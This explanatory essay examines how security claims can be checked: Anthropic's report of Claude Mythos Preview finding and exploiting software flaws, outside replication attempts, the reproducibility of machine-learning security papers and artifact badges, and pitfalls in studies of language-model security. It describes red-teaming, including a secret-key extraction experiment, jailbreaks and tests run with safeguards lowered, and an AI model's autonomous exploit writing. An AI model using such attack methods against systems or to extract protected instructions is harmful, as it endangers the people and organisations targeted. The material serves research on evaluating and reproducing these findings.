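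*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that ran many copies of the model on each program. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. The researchers then started each copy on a different file, taking the highest-rated files first, and the copies could run the program to check suspected flaws. A final copy reviewed each report and filtered out trivial ones. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also worked on the 2025 retest of language-model defences.

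Since nobody had reported these flaws before, the model can't have memorised them. But relying on unreported flaws also makes the claim hard to check, because more than 99% of them were still unfixed when Anthropic made its announcement, so publishing the details would have helped attackers.

### Which claims outsiders can check

A few of the flaws have public fixes. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had been there for 27 years and let an attacker crash a computer over the network. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to use for anything worse than a crash. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

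A fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but it doesn't show how much a person helped, how many failed attempts came first, or which model found the flaw. Readers must rely on Anthropic for that information. The company provided some of it for OpenBSD. It ran its search 1,000 times for a total of under $20,000 and found several dozen other problems. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

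flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* questions Anthropic's account of a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. It points out that FreeBSD fixed the flaw on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic's announcement, and credited Carlini "using Claude" without naming a version. Three days later, an outside team used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to write two working exploits for the flaw in about four hours. The dates are consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement. The outside team's work shows that exploiting the flaw didn't require Mythos Preview, but the team started from a published flaw, whereas Anthropic says Mythos Preview both found it and wrote an exploit.

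Outsiders couldn't check the claim of "thousands" at the time. Human experts paid by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if the same pattern holds, the remaining reports include more than a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic's usual process sends the most serious reports to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical.

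The model probably raises fewer false alarms than AWS's results suggest. Most of the flaws involve errors in how a program uses memory, which standard software can detect while the program runs. Anthropic had earlier sent 112 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the developers of the Firefox browser, who confirmed every one.

Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of some of its unreleased reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it is practically impossible to find a different document with the same code. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one published earlier. A match shows that the report hasn't changed since then, but it doesn't show that the flaw is real or that a model found it.

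Some of Anthropic's other figures compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in an old version of Firefox, while Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. In a test of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 controlled none. Anthropic ran both tests itself.

### The UK government's tests

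The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. An attacker needs to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. In April 2026, the model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs. In May, a newer version did so in 6 of 10 runs.

A single complete run proves that the model can do it, without relying on Anthropic's own claims. The success rates are much less certain. Three successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If both versions had the same true rate of 45%, their success counts would still differ by at least three about a quarter of the time, so the results are only weak evidence that the newer version is better.

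AISI describes its simulated networks as sequences of machines and flaws arranged by experts. The attacker starts with access to the network, which lacks some of the security of a real one. The tests therefore show that the model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but they don't test whether it found thousands of new flaws.

### Did other models find the same flaws?

Within days, outsiders were trying to find the published flaws with other models. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, tested small open models that anyone can download. He reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that these models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (short pieces of text).

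However, AISLE says it "isolated the relevant code" first, so Fort's models did not search whole codebases (quoted in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*). According to the essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated*, the models also received hints and a description of the type of flaw to look for. The experiment shows that small models can recognise these flaws when somebody points to the right place, which is much easier than finding them.

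Anthropic also divided up the code by starting each copy of Mythos Preview from a different file. But its system had to find the right file among many, and a model that raises too many false alarms isn't useful for that. A commenter in the forum discussion counted false alarms in 12 of 18 tests Fort ran on safe code, though nobody seems to have verified the count. At that rate, a search of 1,000 files with one real flaw would produce more than 660 false alarms.

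Vidoc Security, another vendor, used two stronger models that were already public, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that, between them, the models found the flaws in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and the encryption library Botan, but did less well on other examples. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Vidoc chose programs that it already knew to be flawed and had the models review the code in chunks, so its experiment was not an open-ended search for unknown flaws either.

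Better evidence comes from new flaws that other systems have found. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported in June that AISLE had discovered six of the 18 most recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. AISLE uses public records like this to argue that Mythos Preview was never the only AI system able to find serious flaws. The curl results support that claim, but they don't show that a small model could do the same alone, because AISLE's product combines models with a lot of specialised software.

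None of this shows that other models were as good at writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence, also treats finding and exploiting flaws as separate abilities. It notes the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and was released without leading to a catastrophe.

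Outsiders have had few chances to repeat Anthropic's search because the company restricted access to the model it used. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that lets qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. Those accepted can now run similar searches, but with a later model than the one behind the April claims.

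## Rerunning the code of machine-learning security papers

Anthropic kept the model behind its claims from most outsiders, but university researchers can usually publish the code and data behind theirs, which lets another team try to reproduce the results. In machine-learning security, these attempts usually fail before producing any numbers to compare, even though reproduction should be the easiest check.

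### 744 papers from four conferences

In 2023, Olszewski and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to rerun the code of machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security. They looked for every paper from 2013 to 2022 that trained a machine-learning model and reported its performance, and found 744. Many of these papers use machine learning as a tool, for example to guess passwords or spot malicious PDF files, so the results cover more than attacking and defending AI systems.

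Two reviewers read each paper to see whether it described its method and whether its data and code were available. They found that 267 papers did not give the model's settings, such as the number of layers in a neural network, and 168 did not explain how the researchers had trained the model. About 36% of the papers relied on data that the researchers had collected but not released, and nine in ten of those gave no reason.

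The team searched the papers, the researchers' own sites and the wider web, and found code for 298 papers, or 40%. If the code failed when they first ran it, a reviewer spent up to an hour repairing it. They let models train for up to ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the reported figure. A second reviewer checked each outcome, and the team kept the most favourable result. The project took about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing.

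| Outcome | Share of the 298 papers with code |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 56% |
| Ran, but with missing inputs or outputs | 18% |
| Ran and gave different results | 4% |
| Ran and gave the reported results | 20% |

The published shares don't quite add up to 100%. The 20% in the last row is about 59 papers, or 8% of the original 744. But when the code produced a result that the reviewers could compare with the paper, the two matched about five times in six. Olszewski and colleagues therefore found few wrong numbers, though they couldn't check a great many others.

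### Why code stops working

The most common problem was with software packages that the researchers used but hadn't written. Most research programs rely on such packages, and if the researchers don't record which versions they used, the current versions may not work. As late as 2022, some researchers released code that needed an old version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow that the standard installation tool no longer supplied.

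Other repositories lacked files or instructions. One held more than 70 files with no explanation of what to run. Another came without its data, and collecting it again required a $1,000 oscilloscope. The code for a paper that claimed better performance printed only "DONE!" Many researchers had released a demonstration or a tool that couldn't regenerate the figures in their paper.

These failures don't show that the papers' claims are false. A program may have worked on its authors' computer and failed years later because a package changed. The time limits also put some papers at a disadvantage. Somebody who knew the code might have fixed it in a second hour, and a model that needs months of training may fall short of its reported accuracy after ten hours.

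Outsiders can also check a claim without the original code if the paper explains the method well enough for them to rebuild it. Olszewski and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who tried this with 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 62% of them. But if a rebuilt version gives a different result, it is hard to tell whether the original claim is wrong or the rebuilt version is faulty.

### Artifact evaluation and its badges

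Conferences try to prevent these problems through artifact evaluation. An artifact is the material behind a paper, such as its code, data and trained models. After a conference accepts a paper, the authors can submit its artifact to a separate committee, which tries to use it and awards up to three badges.

| Badge | What it means |
|---|---|
| Artifact Available | Anyone can get the material from permanent public storage |
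| Artifact Functional | It comes with instructions, includes the key components and runs |
| Results Reproduced | The committee used it to obtain the paper's main results |

IEEE S&P's *Badges* rules require artifacts to be stored somewhere that provides a permanent identifier, so a GitHub page alone isn't enough. USENIX Security's rules, published on the shared conference website secartifacts, also require a functional artifact to include the scripts and data for the paper's experiments. In 2022, USENIX Security's committee received 114 artifacts and gave 107 the Available badge, 98 the Functional badge and 65 the Results Reproduced badge.

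Even the top badge doesn't mean the experiment was a good test of the claim. A paper that tested its defence only against static attacks could earn all three badges.

A missing badge doesn't always mean that an artifact failed. At PETS, a privacy conference, authors choose which badges to apply for, according to secartifacts' *Badges*.

*Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols et al., 2026) reports that all the top security conferences have introduced artifact evaluation. USENIX also expects authors to have their artifacts available when they submit a paper, and checks availability after provisionally accepting the paper.

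Artifact evaluation committees check submitted code by hand, which is slow, laborious and hard to scale as submissions grow. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models could help.

### Did the committees increase code sharing?

Olszewski and colleagues tested whether more papers came with code after USENIX Security introduced its committee in 2020. They compared the share of papers with code before 2020 to the share from 2020 to 2022, then shuffled the data 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a larger difference. A larger difference appeared in 6.8% of the shuffles (*p* = 0.068), which they treated as too often to count as evidence of a change.

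The committee may still have had an effect that this test missed. The test pooled all four conferences, but only USENIX Security, which supplied about 31% of the papers over the decade, had a committee in those years. If that committee had raised code sharing there by 15 percentage points and nothing had changed elsewhere, the pooled figure would have risen by only about 5 points, which is easy to miss with three years of data. Even a clear rise would have been hard to attribute to the committee, because researchers may have been sharing more code for other reasons.

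The test also measured whether code was available, and the committees are supposed to make sure it works. At USENIX Security, code the committee had evaluated ran more often than code it hadn't, though there were too few papers for a statistical test. Researchers who volunteer for evaluation may also write tidier code in the first place.

Olszewski and colleagues followed the authors' instructions for 19 papers that the committee had evaluated, and agreed with its badges for 15. Most of the disagreements arose because the committee had access to data that the public didn't, or because software packages had changed since the evaluation.

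### Conferences with and without committees

In a follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues made a better comparison by studying two conferences that had run committees since 2017, ACSAC and WiSec, and two that had none, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P. They collected 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 on all kinds of computer security, and allowed results to differ from the reported figures by up to 10%.

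Of these papers, 579 had artifacts, and the team got 35% of them to run. Only 78 papers, or 3.9% of the total, had code that both ran and was meant to reproduce the paper's results. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8%, because most of these papers are not about machine learning. In machine-learning papers, the program usually calculates the reported accuracy itself. Among the 324 machine-learning papers, 36% had artifacts and 39% of those ran, close to the 40% and 44% in the earlier study.

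At ACSAC, artifacts the committee had reviewed were 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than those it hadn't (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ran from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, so the committee may have made no difference there.

Olszewski and colleagues think the difference in procedure explains the contrast. ACSAC's committee spends a month going back and forth with authors, who can fix whatever fails, while WiSec's committee judges each artifact as it arrives. This explanation is plausible, but the two intervals overlap too much to establish that ACSAC's committee did more good than WiSec's. Authors at both conferences also chose whether to take part.

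The follow-up found several badges that no longer matched the public material. Of the 22 artifacts with the Results Reproduced badge, about two thirds ran, a quarter did not, and the rest needed extra hardware or software. One paper held all three badges, but its public code produced only supplementary figures. Two other papers held only the Functional badge, but the team reproduced their results. Their authors had probably never applied for the higher badge.

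### 97 artifacts with the highest badge

In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (2026), Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute looked more closely at how well such artifacts last. They took 97 artifacts with the highest badge from ACSAC and PETS, some from 2020 and the others from a recent year. They tried to use each one with the published instructions, web searches and AI tools, without contacting the authors, and generally gave up after an hour.

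Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, gives the count at each step:

| Step | Artifacts left |
|---|---|
| Held the Results Reproduced badge | 97 |
| The team could find them, with all essential parts | 85 |
| Needed only commonly available hardware and software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Needed less than ten minutes of active effort | 23 |

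Three of the artifacts had stopped working just four months after their evaluation.

The 43 that ran are 44% of the total, the same share as in the 2023 study of machine-learning papers, where most of the code had never been through a committee. This doesn't show that badges are worthless, because the two teams used different rules and different conferences, and Mirkovic and colleagues did not test any artifacts without badges for comparison. They also ruled out 23 artifacts because of the resources required, though some of these might run for a team with the right equipment. Of the 62 that remained, 69% ran. The team assessed only whether the artifacts were usable, not whether the papers' scientific claims were correct.

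### Living artifacts

In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) propose that researchers keep updating artifacts after publication, as programmers do with open-source software. A living artifact would run on public research computers, where other scientists could repair it, adapt it and build on it. The published version would stay unchanged, and each new version would link back to it and credit its contributors.

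Sharing the same computers would remove many of the problems with missing packages and unusual equipment, but somebody still has to do the maintenance. Olszewski and colleagues point out that funding often ends after publication, and that the students who wrote the code move on. They recommend spending money on making future artifacts last rather than on reviving old ones.

Updates also make a claim harder to check. If a maintained version gives a different number from the paper, the cause could be an error in the original or a later contributor's change. The frozen version avoids this problem, but only if it still runs. Researchers often try to ensure this with a container, which packages a program together with the software it needs. In their follow-up, Olszewski and colleagues could no longer build several containers. They are now moving all 579 artifacts to SPHERE, a shared testing facility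 for security researchers.

### Eight intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector monitors a computer for signs of an attack. A provenance-based detector records which programs opened which files and network connections, turns the record into a graph, and often uses a trained model to flag unusual parts of the graph. Researchers have reported near-perfect results for such systems.

Abrar, Shamail and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning*, tried to reproduce the results of eight papers on such systems, all from leading venues and no more than four years old. They ran into incomplete or broken code, missing documentation, unavailable data and unclear descriptions of the experiments. Some papers also did not describe their data preparation, which can affect the results.

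*Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025) rebuilt eight detectors in a single framework, identified nine shortcomings, and concluded that the systems were not ready for practical use. In *PIDSMAKER*, Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) present a shared framework for building and comparing detectors, so that other researchers do not have to rebuild each one.

Even when the code works, a reproduced score can be misleading. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, a preprint, examined a detector called ThreaTrace, which raised 994 alarms on one dataset. Only seven of them fell on items that ThreaTrace's own answer key lists as part of the attack, so 0.7% of the alarms were right. ThreaTrace's scoring nevertheless gives a precision of 93.8%. It counts attack items as detected if an alarm went off within two steps of them in the graph, and it ignores false alarms that are equally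 close to an attack item:

12,847 credited detections / (12,847 credited detections + 843 remaining false alarms) = 93.8%

This makes some sense, because an alarm close to an attack may lead an analyst to it. But the 93.8% is not the share of alarms worth investigating, and anyone who reruns the original scoring will get the same figure.

Moon and colleagues could discover this because ThreaTrace's code was public. They also read the code of eight other detectors. In four of the nine, the software used the correct answers for the test data to choose which model version or alarm threshold to report. The paper on MAGIC, one of the four, describes a threshold based on false alarms during normal activity, but the released code sets it from the test results.

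Rerunning a paper's code also can't show whether a much simpler method would have done as well. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, compared trained detectors with a plain list of the program names and file paths that had appeared during training. On four datasets, the list matched or beat the selected trained detectors on several key measures of alarm quality. On one of these datasets, Theia, which has more detailed records, the team's own more complex model was clearly better than the other trained detectors at identifying the processes involved in an attack.

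## Why results on language models are hard to repeat

A study of a language model can be impossible to repeat even with complete, working code, because the code may query a model that a company runs and can change or withdraw. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers in *Chasing Shadows* to see how often this and similar problems could have affected the results. Companies' contracts and hidden safeguards also make studies harder to repeat, as does researchers' reluctance to publish working attacks.

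### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

Evertz and colleagues searched the 2023 and 2024 papers of eight leading conferences, four on security and four on software engineering. From more than 1,000 keyword matches, they kept the 72 papers that tested the security of language models or relied on them for security work, such as finding flaws in code. Two reviewers from a team of fifteen judged each paper separately and then compared their judgements. They took the 25 disagreements they couldn't settle, out of 648 judgements, to a larger group.

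The reviewers looked for nine pitfalls. They marked a pitfall "present" if it affected the whole paper, "partly present" if it affected some of it, and "likely present" if they had good reason to suspect it but no direct evidence. The table counts only the papers marked "present".

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Researchers train a model on internet data without checking for planted material | 3 |
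| Inaccurate labels | A language model labels data or grades answers, and nobody checks its work | 8 |
| Data leakage | The model has trained on test material | 15 |
| Model collapse | Researchers train a model on text that other models wrote | 10 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on irrelevant clues, such as variable names | 4 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model reads only part of it | 14 |
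| Prompt sensitivity | The result may depend on wording that the researchers never varied | 13 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper extends its findings to models that nobody tested | 14 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify its model exactly | 53 |

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers for pitfalls, which are weaknesses that could have changed a result. Every paper had at least one that affected all or part of it, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found or suspected. Evertz and colleagues did not rerun the studies to see which results would change, so their findings don't show that every paper was wrong. They also did not say which paper had which pitfall, to avoid blaming anyone, so readers can't check the individual judgements.

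Many models used for finding flaws in code process only the first 512 tokens of a function, a pitfall that is easy to miss. One known flaw in the database program PostgreSQL begins 692 tokens into a function, so the faulty line is cut off. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than 512 tokens. Eight of the 15 papers on finding flaws used at least one model with a limit that low.

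### Snapshots that share a name

Companies often sell a series of models under one name. Each fixed, dated version, such as gpt-4-0613, is called a snapshot. If a paper gives the model only as "GPT-4", readers cannot tell which snapshot it used. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 papers (73.6%) did not identify their models precisely, and another nine identified only some of theirs precisely. None of these 62 papers discussed the problem.

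The reviewers marked the pitfall "present" if a study left out even one detail, such as the date of the model snapshot or how much an open model had been compressed. Some of the 53 studies may therefore still be repeatable if someone guesses the missing details.

To measure how much the snapshot matters, Evertz and colleagues gave each model a secret key and told it not to reveal it. They then made about 1,000 attempts to extract the key, divided among 16 kinds of attack. These are the success rates, with the oldest snapshot of each model first:

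| Model | Attack success rate by snapshot |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot revealed its key more than three times as often as the older one, though the two are dated only about two months apart. This 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even if attempts of the same kind had the 0.1 correlation from Kaur's example, which would make 1,000 of them equivalent to about 140 independent attempts. The other differences are much less certain. For example, the last two GPT-4o figures represent about one and two successes, respectively.

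In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful posts, whose creators had specified the model only as GPT-4. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

| Snapshot | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 87.07% | 82.05% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 95.52% | 41.03% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 88.07% | 61.54% |

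The percentages are consistent with a test of 416 posts, 156 of them hateful. The first snapshot detected 128 of the hateful posts and the second detected 64. The models seem to have used different criteria for hate. For one abusive post about unvaccinated people, gpt-4-0613 chose the label "identity hate", while GPT-4.1 classed it as only toxic because it did not incite violence or hatred.

This experiment somewhat exaggerates the ambiguity in the original paper, which came out in 2024 and so can't have used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Evertz and colleagues themselves list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo in their other experiment. Still, if a second team had chosen the wrong one of the first two snapshots, it would have measured half the recall and might have concluded that the method didn't work.

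Companies update models to block known attacks, sometimes without changing the model's name. If a second team can't repeat a jailbreak, the original claim may have been wrong, or the company may have since fixed the weakness. Without the model snapshot and the date of the original test, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

### Compressed copies of open models

Anyone can download and keep an open model, but people often run compressed copies, which store the model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on three open models, using copies from two popular sources, Ollama and TheBloke. The table gives some of the success rates.

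| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.88% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.33% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

Evertz and colleagues note that heavily compressed models seem more vulnerable, but the pattern isn't consistent. Ollama's 2-bit Llama 2 was the least vulnerable copy of that model. Heavy compression may stop one model from following its instructions and make another too incoherent to repeat the key, though the experiment didn't test this.

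Even the compression level doesn't fully identify a model. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time on one of two 8-bit copies of CodeLlama and 63% of the time on the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying the exact file they used. Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the repository and its version code as well as the compression level.

### How common is contamination?

OpenZeppelin suspected contamination in EVMbench. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz and colleagues refer to contamination as "data leakage" and give two figures for the share of papers it affects, 65.2% and 57%.

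The higher figure covers 47 papers, of which 15 are marked "present", 5 "partly present" and 27 "likely present". The paper doesn't explain the lower figure, which probably leaves out the five marked "partly present". That would give 42 papers, or 58.3%, which doesn't quite match, so there may also be a small counting error. For context truncation, leaving out the partly affected papers exactly explains the difference between the two figures, 33.3% and 28%.

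Neither figure is the share of papers with proven contamination. The guidelines told reviewers to expect "likely present" in most cases, because companies rarely reveal what they trained a model on. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. The reviewers also found contamination hard to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement between their separate judgements was 0.28 for contamination and 0.69 for model ambiguity.

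### What contamination does to a score

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of contamination with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the hate-speech experiment, F1 was 0.84 for gpt-4-0613 but 0.57 for gpt-4-0125-preview, which had excellent precision but poor recall. The metric for the contamination experiment was macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for vulnerable code and safe code.

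Researchers trained CodeT5+, a small model for code, to recognise vulnerable functions in three datasets, keeping a fifth of each dataset for testing. They also trained copies with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test functions mixed into the training data. Leaking 20% of the test functions raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the score rose almost linearly as more leaked.

Memorisation alone would produce a similar line. Suppose a model gets 55% of answers right. If it then memorises a fifth of the test and still gets 55% of the rest right, its accuracy rises nine points, to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.55) = 64%, without any improvement in its ability to find flaws.

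Leakage probably has a smaller effect on a large commercial model. CodeT5+ was trained on the leaked functions ten times with the correct answers, whereas a large model may have been trained on a public function only once, without a label and among a vast amount of other text.

Evertz and colleagues also looked for contamination in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes from PrimeVul, one of the three datasets, and asked each model to complete them from the first half. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. They also did not find PrimeVul's software projects in the web archives listed in the 2020 paper on GPT-3.

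They call this strong evidence that the models had not trained on PrimeVul's material. That seems too confident, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, and the archives are older than all seven models. The researchers also report no positive control, such as the same test on text that a model is known to have memorised.

The safest solution is to test a model on material that appeared after its training ended, as Peng and colleagues did with 22 recent thefts. But a newer model's training data may include that material, so a second team using such a model would have to collect new material.

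### Conclusions about models that nobody tested

In 34 of the 72 papers (47.2%), reviewers found conclusions that went beyond the models tested, though in 19 the problem was only partial. For example, researchers might test an attack on a small Llama model and claim that it also works on much larger GPT models. The reviewers agreed less about this pitfall than about any other, with an agreement score of 0.27, perhaps because it is often unclear whether a phrase like "language models are vulnerable" means all language models.

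The secret-key experiment shows how risky such claims are. The success rate of the same set of attacks ranged from 0.1% to just over 70% across the models tested, and a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it resisted them. GPT-4 revealed its key more often than the older snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo but less often than the newer one, so a researcher could have reported either model as safer, depending on which snapshot they tested.

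Researchers have good reasons to experiment on small open models. These models cost less to run, and gradient attacks need access to a model's internal parameters, which companies don't provide for their commercial models. The results can also suggest what to try on a larger model, but researchers still have to run those tests.

### Retired models and hidden safeguards

Naming the snapshot helps only while the company still offers it. The figures above cover every snapshot of the four OpenAI models that was available in July 2025, and outsiders can't repeat the test on a snapshot once OpenAI withdraws it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists lasting access to an unchanging model among the things researchers often need and companies rarely provide.

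Longpre and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell what stopped an attack. When a request fails, a separate filter may have blocked it, the model may have refused, or the website may have cut off the answer. A company can change any of these without telling anyone, so a jailbreak might stop working even though the model is the same.

AI companies' published tests often use set-ups that the public can't buy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some of the safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says that some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities also use lowered safeguards, because they are meant to measure what the model can do rather than how the public product behaves. This is sensible for measuring ability, but anyone who repeats such a test on the public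 product should expect a different result. Other testers work on early versions of a model that OpenAI has not yet released.

### Account bans and legal risk

Many of the attacks described in published research break AI companies' terms of service, which forbid jailbreaks and attempts to get around safeguards. A company can close a researcher's account for this, often without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research.

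"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes only one case of account suspension in detail, to protect the other researchers. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, while he was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Such suspensions can quickly cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees. The paper's evidence comes largely from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common suspensions are. It also leaves out people who decided that the research was too risky to start.

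Researchers in the United States could also face a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access to a computer without permission, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking technical protections on copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues don't cite a case of an AI company suing an academic for testing a model. But they note that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

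"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or a company could set up an independently reviewed appeals process.

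Criminals could claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection would depend on how people behaved, so anyone who broke the rules or the law would lose it. This works better for lawsuits, which come after the event, than for account bans, which a company has to decide on quickly. They acknowledge this difficulty but consider it manageable. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal charges.

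### What has changed since 2024

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the wording still left some doubt about what it covered. At the time, Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher was acting in good faith. In October 2024, speakers at a workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) again called for legal protection.

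In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on a US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, and also covers AI safety research. It protects researchers only if the company whose model they test has adopted it. There doesn't seem to be a public count of account suspensions since 2024, so it is unclear how much the risk to researchers has fallen.

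Legal protection also doesn't give anyone a reason to repeat a study. OpenAI's bug bounty, for example, pays people who report flaws in its systems, which encourages them to look for new ones. The time needed to repeat a study varies a lot. Evertz and colleagues estimate that each of their experiments takes a person about ten minutes to set up, but the two largest need four or five days on specialised processors.

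### The case for withholding attacks

A working attack is useful to anyone who can copy it. Security researchers therefore usually keep a new flaw secret for an agreed period, often 90 days, to give the company time to fix it. Language models are harder to fix than ordinary software, and an attack on one company's model may also work on another's, so publishing the attack may never become safe.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, as the partly published Scots Gaelic answer showed. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers who are unsure of the rules sometimes share their findings only with personal contacts, so whether someone can check a result may depend on whether they know the researchers.

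Researchers can often avoid the conflict by choosing a harmless target. In the secret-key test, a successful attack reveals only a made-up key, so Evertz and colleagues could publish all their code and data. However, a made-up key may be easier to extract from a model than dangerous knowledge.

If the target has to be dangerous, researchers can share the details with a vetted team. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, got early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two new flaws in it. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. OpenAI also gave the UK's AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, and AISI submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse.

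Vetted teams can examine things that ordinary researchers can't, but the public has to trust their conclusions. In this case, much of the account also comes from the company they tested. A company can also let an outsider judge whether it has withheld too much. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, an independent reviewer examines the company's risk report on a "highly capable" model if Anthropic itself considers the report "significantly redacted".

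### Outside evaluators inside the companies

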